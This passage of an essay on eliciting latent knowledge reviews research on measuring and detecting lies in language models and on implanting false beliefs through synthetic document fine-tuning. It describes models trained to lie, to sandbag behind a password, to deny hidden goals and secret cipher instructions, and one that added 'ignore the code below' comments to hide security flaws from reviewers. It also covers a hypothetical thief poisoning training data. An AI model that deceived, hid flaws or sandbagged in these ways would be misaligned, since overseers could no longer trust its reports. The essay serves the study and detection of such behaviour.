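The experiments above compare a probe's output with the truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses no probes and measures what a model believes separately from what is true and what the model states. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for instance in a document meant to persuade an audience. Other prompts ask about the claim neutrally. A language model judges which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answers.

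The answer to the neutral questions counts as the model's belief, but only if it is stable. Ren and colleagues ask three times, and for yes-no claims they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief, and it can't be lying on that example. There are four possible results when it does have one:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Honest? | Is the belief accurate? |
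|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the model makes a true statement and still counts as lying, which agrees with Friedl and colleagues' definition. Only the last column depends on the actual poverty rate, so the measure of honesty would also work for claims that nobody can check.

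Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten leading models from early 2025, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Part of the second correlation could come from the scoring, because larger models gave consistent answers more often and so had more beliefs to contradict. The score also counts evasion as honesty, so a model that dodged every question would score perfectly. No model in the main comparison was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples.

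The labels are fairly reliable. People who checked 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous statement had been true. Its reply matched their label in 83.6% of the cases where it had not been evasive.

MASK's weakness for ELK is that it infers a model's beliefs from the model's own answers. It compares an answer given under pressure with one given without pressure, and assumes that the second is sincere. This assumption fails for a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the footage would. It consistently answers that the diamond is in the room when asked neutrally, and gives the same answer under pressure to say so. MASK would record an honest model with a false belief, even though the predictor had predicted the theft.

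### Evidence that a model knows better

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study by Anthropic, also define a lie by the model's belief. A statement is a lie if the model that generates it believes it to be false, even if it has no intention to deceive. They used five settings in which Claude models make false statements. One is adapted from MASK, and the other four rely on different evidence that the model knows better:

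| Setting | False statement | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | It picks a wrong option when the user seems to plan something harmful | It picks the right option when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | It gives wrong answers to maths problems | It solves them when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret constraint | It denies knowing about an instruction in code | It follows instructions in the same code |
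| Hidden goal | It denies having a hidden goal | It pursues that goal, even in situations unlike its training |

The secret constraint most resembles the SmartVault. Wang and colleagues trained the model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing of any. Someone who can't read the cipher can't tell from the denial that anything is wrong. But the model's behaviour shows that it has decoded the instruction, much as forecasting a torn screen shows that the predictor has kept track of the screen.

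The harm-pressure evidence is less direct. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version and incorrectly in the other, but some lucky guesses could pass this filter. If a model doesn't know the answer to a two-option question and in effect guesses again when the wording changes, it has a one in four chance of being right the first time and wrong the second. MASK reduces this risk by asking several times.

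The evidence for the hidden goal is even more doubtful, because a model could pursue a goal without having any belief about its goals. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of self-knowledge as a difficult case.

They are also cautious about the password lock. They trained the model to imitate a weaker model unless it saw the password, so it may sincerely believe its wrong answers, or have no belief that holds both with and without the password. They showed it its own solutions, still without the password, and asked whether the solutions contained false statements. Its replies separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. They also had it write the next message from an imaginary user, who objected to 77% of the wrong solutions but also to 40% of the right ones. If half of all solutions were wrong, an objection would raise the probability of an error only from 50% to 66%,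 so the second test adds much less evidence than the first.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models more honest and to detect their lies. They used no labelled examples from the test settings, because nobody could provide them in the cases that matter. A similar constraint applies to a reporter. Before intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Training them on unrelated material to answer honestly when a user encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Since the training data contained none of the relevant facts, the improvement is further evidence that the models already had them.

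Lie detection was harder to improve. Asking the model whether its own statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version trained for honesty gave 0.88. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did worse than both. This weakens the case for reading beliefs from activations, but the models in this study mostly labelled their false statements as false when asked, and an owner most needs a probe when a model doesn't do that.

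### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) examines what happens when researchers train a model to lie and verify the belief behind the lie. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. A post on the same work, with the same title, reports that most existing model organisms of lying do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

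Cooney therefore trained 13 new models that reason in writing before they answer. He used this reasoning to verify the hidden belief and checked that the belief carried over to tasks outside the training. He then tested four detectors: a language model that read the reasoning, a detector that used token probabilities, and two probes.

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. On the new model organisms, the two probes and the detector based on token probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that reads the model's reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements). Cooney warns that this result is partly a product of his method, because he selected models whose beliefs could be read in their reasoning.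 His results therefore can't show how well any detector would find a belief that a model never writes down.

Most datasets of lies select their examples more narrowly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains its probes on Liars' Bench, where a reply counts as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. Harm pressure and the password lock also require the model to give the right answer elsewhere. A model that believed a falsehood and stated the opposite would be lying from its own point of view while saying something true, and none of these three datasets would include that case. A probe that tracks truth would therefore get the same score on all three as a probe that tracks belief.

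## Models trained to believe something false

Suppose a language model's training data ended shortly before the governor lost an election. If someone now asks who the governor is, the model names her. It has good grounds for that answer, because everything in its training data about the office mentioned her, but the answer is now false.

A credence would be more useful here than a best guess. Suppose a governor has a 0.2 probability of leaving office each year, and someone asks a model who the governor is three years after its training data ended. The chance that she is still in office is 0.8³, or about 0.51. A model that accounted for the elapsed time would still name her as its best guess, but its credence would show that this answer was only slightly more likely than not to be right. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) argues that a model's probabilities should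 reflect how often governors change.

A model may not allow for the passing of time at all. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred the year that each of 13 models implicitly treated as the present from the verb tenses it preferred. On average, that year differed from the end of the model's training data by only 0.85 years. Such a model might give the old governor a probability near 1, and an honest reporter would report that probability. Asking the model when its data ended may not help. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 as the end of its training data, while its developer, Anthropic, gives August 2023.

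A wrong name can have other causes. *Mind the Gap* (2021) mentions a model trained on news up to 2019 that confused the American and Russian presidents, whose names often appeared together that year. Models also sometimes decline to answer instead of giving an outdated answer. *TiEBe* (2025) found that accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, around and after the end of most models' training data, but that most models declined to answer more often.

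An outdated belief is a poor test of whether a probe tracks belief or truth, because the model never read about the new governor and so has no true answer for the probe to find. A better test would use a model that had the right answer and then learned a wrong one.

### Writing a false claim into the training data

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) produces such models. Researchers train an existing model on thousands of generated texts that take a false claim for granted. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe these steps:

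1. Researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, and reduce it to a few key facts.
2. A language model thinks of documents that might mention each fact, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and writes them.
3. A language model revises the documents to make them more realistic and consistent with the description.
4. The researchers train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were ordinary text from the internet.

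Wang and colleagues implanted 12 claims, mainly in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two other methods: a persuasive prompt, and "mechanistic editing", which directly alters the weights that link a subject to a fact about it.

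Both studies treat belief as a matter of degree, shown by how consistently a model behaves as if the claim were true.

### Using the claim and defending it

Wang and colleagues questioned the models in four ways. They used two multiple-choice tests, one of which offered the true and the false answer side by side, and a set of open questions about the topic. In the hardest test, they gave the model full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asked it to reason about which was more likely to be real. On most tests the trained models gave answers that fitted the implanted claims, but their scores on the hardest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

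A model can use a false claim in one task and reject it in another. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under the real inverse square law, but to an eighth under a false inverse cube law. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when it saw descriptions of both laws.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows an "ignore the code below" comment. They also told the model to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added such comments, as if to keep reviewers away from the flaws. But when it had to compare the two descriptions, it almost always recognised that the claim was false. A definition of belief based on action and one based on considered judgement would give opposite verdicts on this model. (The same claim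 in a prompt had a similar effect, so the experiment gives no special evidence about SDF.)

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would use an implanted claim in less direct tasks. They asked a model trained on the cake claim to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Models trained with SDF used most of the implanted claims in such tasks, as did models that were only given a persuasive prompt, but mechanistic editing mostly failed to produce this effect.

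The difference between SDF and prompting appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the false claims in three ways. They told the models that someone had just trained them on a falsehood and that they should answer from first principles, asked them to find mistakes in a text based on the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained with SDF usually defended it, except for some of the most absurd claims.

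Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that current training may not teach models to question their own beliefs, so a future model could do better.

The probability a model gave to the false answers before training predicted how well training implanted a claim, explaining nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Documents labelled as false still implanted the claims, except for the egregious ones. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with an instruction to *pretend* that the claim was true, it no longer endorsed the claim once they removed the instruction. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays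 a role but not its ordinary beliefs.

### What a truth probe should find

If the cake claim has fully replaced what the model believed before, the possible reporters give these answers about the right temperature:

| Target | Output |
|---|---|
| Truth | 350°F |
| Best guess | 450°F |
| Credence | A high probability for 450°F |
| Knowledge | No answer, because the belief is false |

A human simulator would also answer 350°F, as most bakers would. In the hidden theft case, the honest answer was true and the human simulator's was false, but here it is the other way round. A reporter that gives the honest answer in both cases can't be following the truth or human opinion.

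Both studies applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on correct and incorrect Spanish translations, then tested it on simple statements about cities and numbers, where its accuracy averaged 0.95. Slocum and colleagues used 200 general-knowledge questions. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were the most egregious claims.

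These classifications would count as errors in the experiments that score probes against the right answers. Slocum and colleagues instead take them as evidence that the model believes the claim. This is reasonable if the probe still detects belief after the fine-tuning, but their own results are a reason for caution. The probes also classified claims as true when the model had only read them in a prompt, although prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged.

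### Why "true" doesn't settle the question

Like the earlier probes that failed on negated sentences, this one might respond to something other than belief, such as how familiar a statement is to the model. Training on forty thousand documents about hot ovens would make "cakes bake at 450°F" more familiar whether or not the model believed it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may have tracked coherence or likelihood.

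Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the training changed what the model believes or only what it says. She also thinks it equally likely that her probe reads belief or familiarity, and that the two questions are independent. There are then four equally likely combinations:

| What changed | Probe reads belief | Probe reads familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | "True" | "True" |
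| Only what the model says | "False" | "True" |

If the probe outputs "true", three combinations remain. The belief changed in two of them, so the probability that the training succeeded rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the probe measures belief in only one, so the probability that it is a good probe of belief falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If she already knew from other tests that the belief had changed, she would learn nothing about the probe from the output "true", because both kinds of probe would give that result.

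### What "false" could mean

If the probe outputs "false" for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, it may be reading the model's belief correctly. The model may have learned to talk and write code as if the claim were true while still believing that cakes bake at 350°F.

The new belief might also be real while the old one survives beside it. The model could use 450°F when it plans a recipe but still have the association with 350°F from its original training. A probe trained on ordinary facts might pick up the old association, which no longer guides what the model does, and so misread the current belief. Wang and colleagues note that many methods for removing knowledge from a model leave it in the weights, where a little further training can bring it back.

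The probe could also have detected a mark left by the fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues studied this with adversarial probes, which they trained to find any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one.

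These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including some that had passed the ordinary probes. Whether they succeeded depended on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Did SDF beliefs withstand challenge? | Did adversarial probes detect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
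| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly | Two out of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

Even if a probe can detect that an implanted claim is false, the model may still believe the claim. The true implanted claims make it less likely that the probes only detected generated text. But when Slocum and colleagues examined one of the probes, they found that it also relied on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The generated documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web text, which may have helped the probe identify the false claims. A model could associate a claim with unusual text and still believe it, just as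 a person can believe something they remember learning from an odd book.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

To find out whether a probe reads familiarity, researchers need a claim that the model has seen often but doesn't believe. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained to pretend would suit this test. They had seen many conversations based on the false claim, but no longer endorsed it. In these models, a probe that reads belief should classify the claim as false, and one that reads familiarity should classify it as true.

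Researchers could change the representation, as in the umbrella example, to help decide whether a "false" reading comes from an unused older belief. If they shift the probe's reading from 350°F to 450°F and the model's recipes and budgets stay the same, the probe has probably found something the model no longer uses.

Probing beliefs related to the implanted claim provides another check, because it can reveal differences between models that probing the claim alone would miss. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test whether training on "a new planet was discovered in 2025" also shifts a model's credence in "astronomy textbooks will be updated in 2026". A 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable, but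 the implanted claim didn't always shift related beliefs much.

Wang and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which researchers train the model itself to distinguish implanted falsehoods from its genuine beliefs. For example, they could implant 100 false claims, teach the model to recognise 50 of them as false, and see whether it then recognises the other 50. If it does, it has kept some information that sets the implanted claims apart, though this could again reflect how it learned them. If it fails, that is strong evidence that it has kept no usable trace of the truth.

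In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to try to make it believe any new claim placed in a special tag. The training documents covered many false claims, and each document was preceded by its claim in the tag. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. But when repeatedly contradicted, this model gave up its claims more often than models trained on a single claim.

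They then converted activations from the middle of the network into words and measured how strongly words like "false" and "incorrect" came up. In the original model, these words were prominent when it processed a false claim. In the model trained with tags, they were no more prominent for a false claim than for a true one. This suggests the model wasn't silently rejecting the claim, but a model could disbelieve it without activating these words.

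A test of belief becomes less informative the more researchers train a model on it. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning the tag. This made it cite the prompt less, but they warn that the reward may have taught it to hide the claim's source without changing how much it believed the claim.

### When the reporter is right and the belief is wrong

In the vault example, an implanted belief could lead the owner to lose her diamond. Suppose a thief adds maintenance manuals and trade articles to the predictor's training data, all written as if the vault's lock stays shut in a power cut, when in fact it opens. If the training data includes no footage of a power cut, nothing corrects the error. The predictor then gives the diamond a 0.98 chance of staying in the room under a plan that cuts the power. The reporter translates this perfectly, so the owner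 approves the plan, and the thief gets in when the lock opens.

Plausible claims are the easiest to implant, and the owner is least likely to question them. They are also the ones that the adversarial probes failed to detect. Slocum and colleagues found that far fewer than 40,000 different texts were enough to implant a plausible claim if the model read each text several times. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed an implanted claim, but probably because the documents had presented the claim as surprising, and a careful thief would leave such wording out.

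Some beliefs formed this way are true and instilled with good intentions. Anthropic uses SDF as one step in aligning its Claude models, with documents that fit its constitution for them. But if a developer made a mistake in such documents and the model came to believe it, a reporter of belief would report the mistake just as it would report a thief's lie that the model believed.

The owner therefore has to check some of the predictor's beliefs against the world. A second model can help only if it learned from different documents, since two models trained on the same false manuals may both be wrong about the lock. Random checks would give her a rough estimate of how often the predictor is wrong, but they would probably miss a planted claim. If the predictor has 10,000 beliefs about the vault and she can check 200, the chance that she checks the one about the lock is 2%.

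As with the frozen sensor, she can do better by asking what the 0.98 depends on. The reporter might answer that the figure would fall to 0.1 if the lock opened in a power cut. She can then test this by switching off the power while a guard holds the diamond, and trying the door.
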